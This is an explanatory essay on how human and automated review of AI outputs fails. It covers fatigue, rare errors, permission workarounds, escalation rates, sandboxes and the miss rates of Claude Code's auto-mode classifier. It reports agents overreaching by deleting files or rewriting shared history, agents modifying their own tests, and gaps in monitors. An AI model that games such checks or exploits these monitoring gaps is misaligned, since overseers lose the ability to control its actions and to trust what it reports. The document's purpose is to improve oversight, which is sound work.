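An AI-drafted message is harder to review because the reviewer sees the machine's answer from the start. Many American hospitals have tried systems that draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts by giving 20 primary care doctors simulated messages with AI-drafted replies. They planted errors in four of the drafts.

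On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, so in roughly another quarter of cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in.

Rarity can't explain much of this, because four errors in one sitting is far more than a usable system should produce. Automation bias probably contributed, since doctors read a fluent draft before thinking of their own answer. Some doctors may also have put in little effort because the patients weren't real. The catch rate is a rough estimate, based on only 20 participants and four errors. It could be higher in a clinic where doctors know their patients, or lower if errors are rarer there.

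Studies of live systems suggest that doctors don't just send whatever the AI writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots doctors seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies by Tai-Seale and colleagues, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages.

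Like the edited clinical notes described earlier, these results suggest that doctors don't rubber-stamp everything, but they don't show what share of errors doctors catch. The extra reading time may have gone into checking, or there may have been more to read. Doctors in the pilots could also ignore a draft and write their own reply, which is an easy way to deal with a bad one. The pilots would be a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital expected doctors to use the drafts to save time.

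### Better models and more sensitive detectors

The low-prevalence effect predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI models improve. This doesn't require any loss of effort. A reviewer who weighs the costs sensibly should reject an output only if the evidence favours "wrong" over "acceptable" by a ratio of more than

(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

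When the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 1%, the first part of this expression rises from 9 to 99, so the reviewer needs 11 times as much evidence to reject an output. Many wrong outputs that the reviewer would have rejected at the 10% rate will now pass.

The table applies this rule to a reviewer whose sensitivity is 2, meaning that wrong outputs look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than acceptable ones. It weights a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

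| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | Acceptable outputs rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 8.1 | 247 |
| 1% | 58% | 4.2 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.8 | 2 |

Fewer errors get through as the model improves, so a falling catch rate is no reason to prefer a worse model. But cutting the model's errors to a hundredth cuts the number that get through only to about a tenth. The reviewer also contributes less as errors become rarer, and at an error rate of 0.1% reads about 6,000 outputs for every error stopped.

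An organisation might want a higher catch rate because a miss does it more harm than the reviewer assumes. To catch about 91% of errors at an error rate of 0.1%, this reviewer would have to reject roughly 257 acceptable outputs in every 1,000, and would stop only about one error. Few organisations would tolerate that for long. The solution is to raise sensitivity by giving the reviewer information that makes wrong outputs easier to tell from right ones.

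People may not follow this rule exactly, and the table leaves out the break-even error rate, below which a reviewer may reasonably stop looking. The experiments behind the prediction mostly had people search images, usually with targets in 2% to 5% of them, while checking a dose in a note or a condition in a program involves reading and background knowledge. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same planted errors among otherwise sound drafts, with errors in 20% of the drafts for one group and 2% for the other. If both groups caught the same share of the errors, the prediction would be wrong for this kind of work.

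A similar problem can arise when an organisation makes its detector more sensitive. Suppose it adjusts the detector from the earlier example to flag 99% of harmful outputs instead of 90%, and this raises the share of acceptable outputs flagged from 5% to 15%. If 1% of outputs are harmful, reviewers now get about 158 flags per 1,000 outputs instead of 58, and only 6% of those flags are correct instead of 15%.

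| | Original detector | More sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |
| Total flags | 58 | 158 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 6% |
| Harmful outputs stopped if reviewers act on 80% of correct flags | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Harmful outputs stopped if reviewers act on 50% of correct flags | 4.5 | 5.0 |

If reviewers pay as much attention to each flag as before, they will stop slightly more harmful outputs with the more sensitive detector. But they will have nearly three times as many flags to read. If they acted on 80% of the original detector's correct flags, they must act on at least 73% of the new detector's correct flags to stop as many harmful outputs as before. If they act on only 50%, they will stop 5.0 harmful outputs instead of 7.2.

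The hospital evidence makes such a decline plausible but doesn't establish its size. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders and more repeats were less likely to accept them. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders, possibly because their patients were taking more drugs. The paper also cites an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. An organisation that adjusts a detector should therefore measure how often reviewers act on correct flags before and after the change, rather than rely on the detector's accuracy.

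Improving the AI model can also make an unchanged detector less useful to the people who read its flags. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 15% to 2%. An organisation that introduces a better model may need to set the detector to flag fewer outputs and accept that it will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

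## Workarounds that leave the check in place on paper

People who receive more flags, prompts or drafts than they can examine sometimes ignore them, but many find an easier way to make the system record a completed check. Hospital researchers call such habits *workarounds*. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines them as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow", although in practice some last for years.

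### Barcodes on doorjambs

In many hospitals, nurses must scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the drug before giving it, so that a computer can compare both with the prescription. Koppel and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround for these systems. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs or the rings on their belts, and they scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them on one cart. The computer could still confirm that a drug matched a barcode, but not that the right patient was about to receive it.

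Nurses also overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. The system records these overrides, but scanning a barcode on a doorjamb creates the same record as scanning one on a patient's wrist, so a hospital that counted only overrides would miss this workaround.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of causes for the workarounds, including chewed or soaked wristbands, smudged labels, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. Sometimes a nurse had to wake a patient to scan the wristband. Most of the workarounds came from poor process design, and the researchers recommended making the official procedure easier to follow than to avoid.

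### Shadow security

Office workers also improvise when they decide they can't follow a rule. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) went back to the energy company interviews described earlier and found that many employees had devised their own protections. The researchers call these *shadow security* because security staff and senior managers usually don't see them.

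All 118 employees in this analysis knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords they rarely used, but took some care to protect the paper. Forty-three found ways around security measures that blocked their work. For example, one learned to ask people to change a file's extension so the company's filter would let it through.

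These protections can be weaker than their users think. One employee copied files to an unencrypted USB stick and deleted them afterwards. The researchers give this as an example of false security, because other people can often recover deleted files. Employees also learned habits from their line managers, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight interviewees said nobody seemed to act on the problems they reported. A company in this position may hear few complaints and conclude its rules are working.

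The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. Kirlappos's (2016) doctoral thesis, which has the same title, extended the research to a second large organisation. Across the two organisations, the research included 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses.

Kirlappos and colleagues advise organisations to learn from workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them, because each one shows where a rule conflicts with the job. Even so, the rule should sometimes stay. For example, waking a patient to scan a wristband may be worth the trouble if two patients on the ward have the same surname. But if a hospital bans doorjamb barcodes without fixing unreadable wristbands, staff will probably find another workaround.

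Reviewers of AI outputs also work around checks. They may judge an output by something quicker to read, approve whole classes of action in advance, or pass the check to another AI.

### Judging code by its plan, tests or summary

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose output rose from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all would take 25 to 50 hours a week, so developers in this position look for something shorter to judge.

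Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several relied on the agent's plan instead of following its work, which they assumed would match the plan. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. Reading the plan is a good way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, and it takes much less time than reading the code. But the agent writes the plan before the code, so the plan can't reveal mistakes in carrying it out. Another interviewee said that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes go off on a tangent.

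Others relied on tests, small programs that run the code and check the results. One interviewee argued that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. This is reasonable because tests run the actual code and aren't subject to fatigue. But they check only what somebody thought to include, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that agents may modify their own tests.

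Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong and the tests catch 40 of them, a higher share than many human reviewers catch. A reviewer who approves every change that passes the tests will also approve the other 10. If an agent misreads the task and writes tests based on the same misreading, the tests might catch only 15, and the reviewer would approve the other 35. In both cases the record shows a test run and a human approval, although the reviewer checked only the test results.

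Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees skimmed the agent's explanation of what it had changed and why. One checked whether the work matched the agent's stated reasoning. This can reveal a mismatch, but not an error present in both the reasoning and the work. Another interviewee estimated that agents were wrong about their reasons 10% of the time, and that they sounded confident even then.

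Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. That review took real effort, but someone new to a language may be unable to tell whether code that looks right is correct.

One developer took no shortcuts, reading and approving every line because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Others checked prototypes lightly, which makes sense if a failure would only spoil a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how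 common they are.

Tidy code may itself make reviewers less careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The paper proposes that reviewers examine polished code less deeply and therefore find fewer of its errors. When people wrote all the code, tidiness was at least weak evidence that the author had taken care. An AI model can write tidy code whether or not the logic is right, so tidiness is now weaker evidence of quality.

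But some writers in the collection had become more suspicious of AI code and read it more closely than a colleague's, so the net effect could be either more or less careful review. An AI model did the initial labelling of the documents, some of which may be AI-written, and some come from companies promoting their products. Agarwal and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

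In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said they were more willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence beyond automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code later. Reviewers' behavior may differ from these stated preferences. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

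### What pull-request records show

Software projects keep detailed records of code review. A *pull request* is a proposed change that others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It also compares agent-written and human-written requests within projects that had both.

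| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 20,621 (61%) | 2,781 (29%) | 1,924 (35%) |
| Reviewed only by agents | 7,625 (23%) | 3,939 (41%) | 1,932 (35%) |
| Reviewed only by people | 1,316 (4%) | 552 (6%) | 920 (17%) |
| Reviewed by both | 4,034 (12%) | 2,344 (24%) | 798 (14%) |

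Only 16% of the agent-written requests had a record of a person taking part in the review. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. But a comment doesn't prove that someone read the change carefully, since Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as direct human review.

The comparison within projects suggests that people don't avoid AI-written code in particular. They took a recorded part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written requests and 31% of human-written ones. But 26% of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a fault, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. A developer may need to read the code closely to give such an instruction, or may just be passing on an error message from a failed test.

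In a separate set of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written requests developers merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written requests. This is evidence against a steady rise in unchecked merging. These figures are hard to compare with Duma and colleagues' because the two studies used different samples and counted reviews differently.

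But for 40.1% of the agent-written requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work had examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agent-written requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. The developer didn't write the code and may judge it as an outsider would, but did write the instructions, and may well approve code that follows them even if they were wrong.

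Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented less. The two trends are compatible, since more requests may now get a human reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

Findings on merge speed and comments are harder to reconcile:

- Agarwal and colleagues found that developers merged agent-written requests several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. Salerno and colleagues cite a similar result from Gao and colleagues.
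- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared matched samples of 2,275 merged requests of each kind. The agent-written ones went through slightly faster but drew more comments, 2.24 on average against 1.54. The median was one comment for both.
- Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

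Part of the disagreement probably comes from the mix of agents. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' samples, requests from the agent Devin drew more comments than human-written ones, while requests from OpenAI's Codex drew fewer. A study with more Codex requests would tend to find less discussion. The gap in averages also came from a small number of heavily discussed requests.

Even if the studies agreed, these measures would be weak evidence of how carefully people read the code. A reviewer may merge a change quickly because it corrects a spelling mistake, or because they didn't read it. A long discussion may come from close reading, or from an agent needing five attempts to fix one fault. Later bugs are better evidence, and the findings on them are fairly reassuring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent-written pull requests were about as likely as human-written ones to introduce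 bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, developers often give agents routine work such as documentation, where serious bugs may be less likely.

### Permission given in advance

Users can also let a coding agent run certain commands without asking again. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

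Many of the rules were much broader than they looked. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. Because a Python command can run any script the agent has written, Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of users who created a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who created a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission. Otherwise, about half of those who created a rule did, which is 24% of all users.

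A rule that lets an agent run any command starting with "python" leaves the check in place on paper, as a barcode on a doorjamb does. The permission system still requires approval for other commands, so an employer can truthfully say that developers control what their agents run. But the developer has approved every Python command in advance, whatever it does.

These figures don't measure how much risk users were taking. The 62% includes anyone who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command. Some of the sessions with prompts turned off may have run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, and a minority of heavy users could account for many of these sessions. The figures also cover the period before Anthropic's automated check became the default.

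A narrow standing permission can improve review. If a command can only list files, there is little reason to ask about it 30 times a day, and fewer prompts leave the developer with more attention for the others. Broad rules are more likely to cause trouble when people create them because they are tired of answering. Prompts often offer a "don't ask again" option, so users can make a lasting decision when they mainly want to get back to work.

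Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. Their decisions depended on the risk, whether the action fitted the task, and where the agent was running. A user who grants a standing permission decides before knowing any of these things. Someone who lets an agent delete files in a test project may forget that the permission still applies when the agent later works on customer records.

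Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. This matters for tools that learn from users' decisions, such as Hedwig, which adjusts when it asks for a developer's input based on the developer's past decisions and feedback. If the developer approved most requests without reading them, a system like this could learn to stop asking about actions that nobody had examined.

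Some experimental evidence suggests that people find it hard to write good rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that, in the permission-prompt experiment described earlier, policies participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or automated review. But the 113 participants supervised only one simulated day of work. After months of prompts, people approving individual actions might do worse, while a written policy would work as well as it did on the first day.

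### Handing the check to another AI

In Duma and colleagues' sample, agents alone reviewed almost six times as many agent-written requests as people alone did. Anyone can usually see that an agent did the review, because the comments appear under the agent's own account. AI use is harder to detect when a person asks an AI system for an opinion and submits it as their own, because the record names only the person. A developer can ask a chatbot whether a change looks safe and then press "approve", a paid rater can paste in an output and copy the model's score, and an academic referee can have a model write the review.

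Data from public code projects can list comments from automated accounts as human. Duma and colleagues removed 588 such comments on agent-written requests and 539 on human-written ones. They identified the accounts partly by usernames that looked automated, but they had no such clue when a person pasted an AI's comment into an ordinary account.

Delegating a check can improve it, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Some writers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection say that automated reviewers find real defects within minutes. One document reports that the tool CodeRabbit caught about 82% of planted bugs, with a false positive rate of 15%. Others say that such tools comment on style but miss faults that appear only under heavy use, or flag safe database queries. Agarwal and colleagues leave open how these tools affect code quality. The effect probably depends on the tool,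 the type of error and how well the human reviewer would have done.

A second AI opinion is most useful when the two systems make different mistakes. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Suppose the first agent is wrong on 5 of 100 tasks, and the agents always agree when the first is right. If the second agent repeats one in ten of the first agent's errors, only about 0.5% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If it repeats six in ten, about 3% will be wrong, and comparing the answers will have caught only two of the five errors. Giving both agents the same prompt makes shared errors more likely, because any ambiguity in it can mislead both.

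Besides catching errors, code review teaches developers how a program works, which someone needs to know when it breaks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people using coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without an agent. The experiment concerned writing code, but people may understand even less if an AI also reviews the code, because then nobody needs to read it.

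Delegating review to an AI model can also mislead an organisation, even when it catches more errors. Suppose a reviewer secretly relies on a model that catches 80% of errors, and the company credits the reviewer with that rate. The company then unknowingly adds the same model as an automated check before the reviewer. It expects the model to catch 80 of every 100 errors and the reviewer to catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving 4. But the reviewer asks the model about outputs it has already passed, and it will probably pass most of them again. Close to 20 errors would then get through, nearly five times as many as the company expected.

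The company could avoid this by choosing a different model for the new check, but only if it knows which one the reviewer uses. Reviewers have little reason to tell the company if its policy forbids them to use AI. The energy company's employees spoke openly about their workarounds after a promise of no reprisals. An employer could make the same promise when asking reviewers about AI, and let them name the model they used when they approve an output.

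## How many decisions to send to a person

Reviewers look for workarounds when they receive more than they can examine, so an organisation can reduce the temptation by sending them less. A system's *escalation rate* is the share of its outputs or actions that it sends to a person. A higher rate lets a person see more of what the AI does, but if each request makes the reviewer less attentive to the next, a system that escalates everything can let more harm through than one that escalates half.

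### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a formula. When a reviewer reaches request number ℓ, the chance that they stop a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can answer before they start to tire. Up to that point they catch everything. Their reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

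With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is stopping only half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Average reliability is 0.87 over 50 requests and 0.56 over 100. The table assumes that an agent takes 100 actions, that software ranks them by risk, and that the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the requests. The share of the danger in each row is an invented figure. For example, the riskiest 50 actions account for 90% of it.

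| Actions sent to the reviewer | Share of the danger they hold | Average reliability | Share of the danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.87 | 78% |
| 75 | 97% | 0.67 | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.56 | 56% |

The last 50 actions account for only a tenth of the danger, but checking them tires the reviewer and makes them miss far more than that tenth among the other actions.

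This depends on the order of the requests. A reviewer who checked all 100, starting with the riskiest, would stop about 85% of the danger, compared with 78% for one who checked only the riskiest 50 in mixed order. The loss comes from harmless requests that arrive before dangerous ones. A coding agent asks for permission as it works, so nobody can sort its requests in advance. But a doctor who checks a day's draft notes in one sitting could start with the riskiest. Splitting the 100 requests evenly between two reviewers would also help, stopping 87% of the danger.

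Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many deliberately hard to judge, and had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored the risk of actions that simple rules couldn't settle.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
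| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Many dangerous actions got through even at the safest rate, partly because the automatic scores did not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well. When Turan left reviewer fatigue out of the calculation and counted a missed disaster as 50 times as bad as a needless question, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person.

The best rate is below 100% because the model assumes that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. No human reviewer took part. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. The set of actions is small and contains far more danger than ordinary work.

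The ranking by risk is also open to dispute. Turan had an AI model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model rated 87 of the 125 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. If people differ as much, an organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept before software can pick out the riskiest half.

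### How fast reviewers tire in practice

A system can also adjust what it sends as the reviewer tires. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that decides case by case whether an AI or a person should answer. Earlier systems treated a person's accuracy as constant throughout the day, but FALCON also takes into account how many cases the person has already handled. In its simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve and levels off. Training rewards FALCON for each correct answer and penalises it if the person's workload goes outside set limits.

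Zhang and colleagues used four sets of images to test a system that tracks reviewers' fatigue. It was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier system, averaged over different ways of dividing the work. On one set, its lead was 5 points when the simulated reviewers tired quickly, but less than 1 point when they stayed accurate. Tracking fatigue therefore helps little if reviewers don't tire much.

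The only human fatigue data in the tests come from a 1997 study of radiologists. As they read 100 mammograms in a row, their correct recall rate, roughly the share of problem cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues applied this decline to simulated people classifying images of colon tissue, and no radiologist worked with FALCON.

That decline is much gentler than Turan's, and it reverses the result of the example with 100 actions. If the radiologists' rate fell steadily, it averaged 75% over the first 50 cases and 72% over all 100. A reviewer with the same decline would stop about 68% of the danger by reviewing the riskiest 50 actions, and 72% by reviewing all 100. Sending only the riskiest half would stop more danger than sending everything only if that half held more than 96% of the danger. With Turan's curve, the half would need to hold more than 64%.

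Radiologists are trained to read images for hours, whereas a developer answers prompts in the middle of other work. Sending fewer decisions can keep reviewers from getting worse, but it can't fix a low catch rate at the start. In proportion, Anthropic's testers declined about as steeply as Turan's reviewer, but they started at a catch rate of only about 17%, so they would have missed most of the danger at any escalation rate.

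An organisation therefore needs to know how quickly its reviewers' performance declines and how well its software ranks risk. If performance declines slowly and the ranking is mediocre, reviewing everything may stop more harm. But it takes twice as many reviews in this example, and people with a limited compliance budget may not do them all properly.

### Deciding what to leave out

Most published advice is to sort decisions by consequence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still decide on actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that affect the outside world, or in which the system has low confidence.

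Some products already work roughly like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

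Sorting also changes how often reviewers see something wrong. In the earlier example of a detector that flags suspicious outputs, 1% of all outputs were harmful, but 15% of the flagged ones were. A reviewer who gets only the flagged outputs sees errors far more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. If the software instead blocks what it flags and a person reviews the rest, that person sees errors even less often than without sorting. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the software blocks 8 of them. The reviewer then has to find the other two among more than 900 actions, which is close to the worst conditions for human attention.

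Reviewers who get too few decisions can become disengaged and lose the skills they need for oversight, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people even when a machine could make them.

### Sandboxes and undo

Some decisions become unnecessary if the agent runs in a sandbox, where it can't do much damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script the agent runs.

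The sandbox has to restrict both internet and file access, because an agent with open internet access could send out passwords it finds on the computer, and one with free access to files could change the settings that confine it. Inside the sandbox, the agent runs commands without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when it tries to reach something outside. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a developer who used to get 80 prompts a day would get about 13.

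A sandbox can be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary jobs, such as running tests or building a program. The tool then offers to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off entirely. Yet an agent in a working sandbox can still delete the project's files or leak a password the user shared with it.

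Being able to undo an agent's changes helps with damage that a sandbox doesn't prevent. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to fix. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect. After each command, it gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. When the agent finishes, the user reviews all the changes together and decides whether to keep them.

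This interrupts the user less and gives them better information, because the final review shows what the commands did. But reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of them. For example, it saw that a formatting tool had deleted two documents, restored them, and then read the script. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One script deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere, and the agent assumed this was a normal part of publishing software.

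The original files were still safe in those three cases because the user could reject the changes, but the experiment didn't test whether users would reject them. Someone reviewing a long list of changed files at the end of a task could easily accept the same explanation the agent accepted.

On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS and OpenAI's Codex, which uses a sandbox, each required an average of 0.4 decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. A program answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. The counts leave out the final review, so they measure interruptions rather than the total effort of checking.

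### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model makes most of the decisions that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic describes three levels. Reading and searching files needs no approval, because it changes nothing. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since developers can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends rules that would let the agent run any Python script, so the broad permissions many users have set up don't bypass the second model.

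The second model works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier.

| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
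|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage unblocks about 810 of every 10,000 acceptable actions, but also about 10 of every 100 overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 1% of the fast filter's blocks would be right, compared with about 17% after both stages. The full system's miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 29%.

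In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. However, this means the model sometimes can't determine where the agent got its information, such as whether it looked up the number of a job it cancelled or made the number up.

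When auto mode blocks an action, it normally gives the agent the reason and lets it try another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting anyone, so a somewhat cautious filter is tolerable. If the fast filter sent its flags straight to users, they would get 850 needless prompts for every 10,000 acceptable actions.

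Anthropic has since had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the system by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%.

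The evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own mode. In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10 on a scale where deleting rows from a live database scores 7. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 sessions contain serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all 6. If they flag 95 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 1,000 automatic ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The planted-command experiment is better evidence that the automated check stops more than people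 do.

Removing prompts can also give colleagues more code to review. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This comparison isn't randomised either, so auto mode may not be the cause.

### Rules that people write in advance

Users could settle many decisions with a few general rules. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

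One group had to approve each action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participants. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Every action approved by the user | AI review first | Rules written in advance |
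|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but after statistical adjustment they blocked 20 percentage points less than asking people to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than AI review, but that gap wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by the rules could also be due to chance, although the saving would probably grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once.

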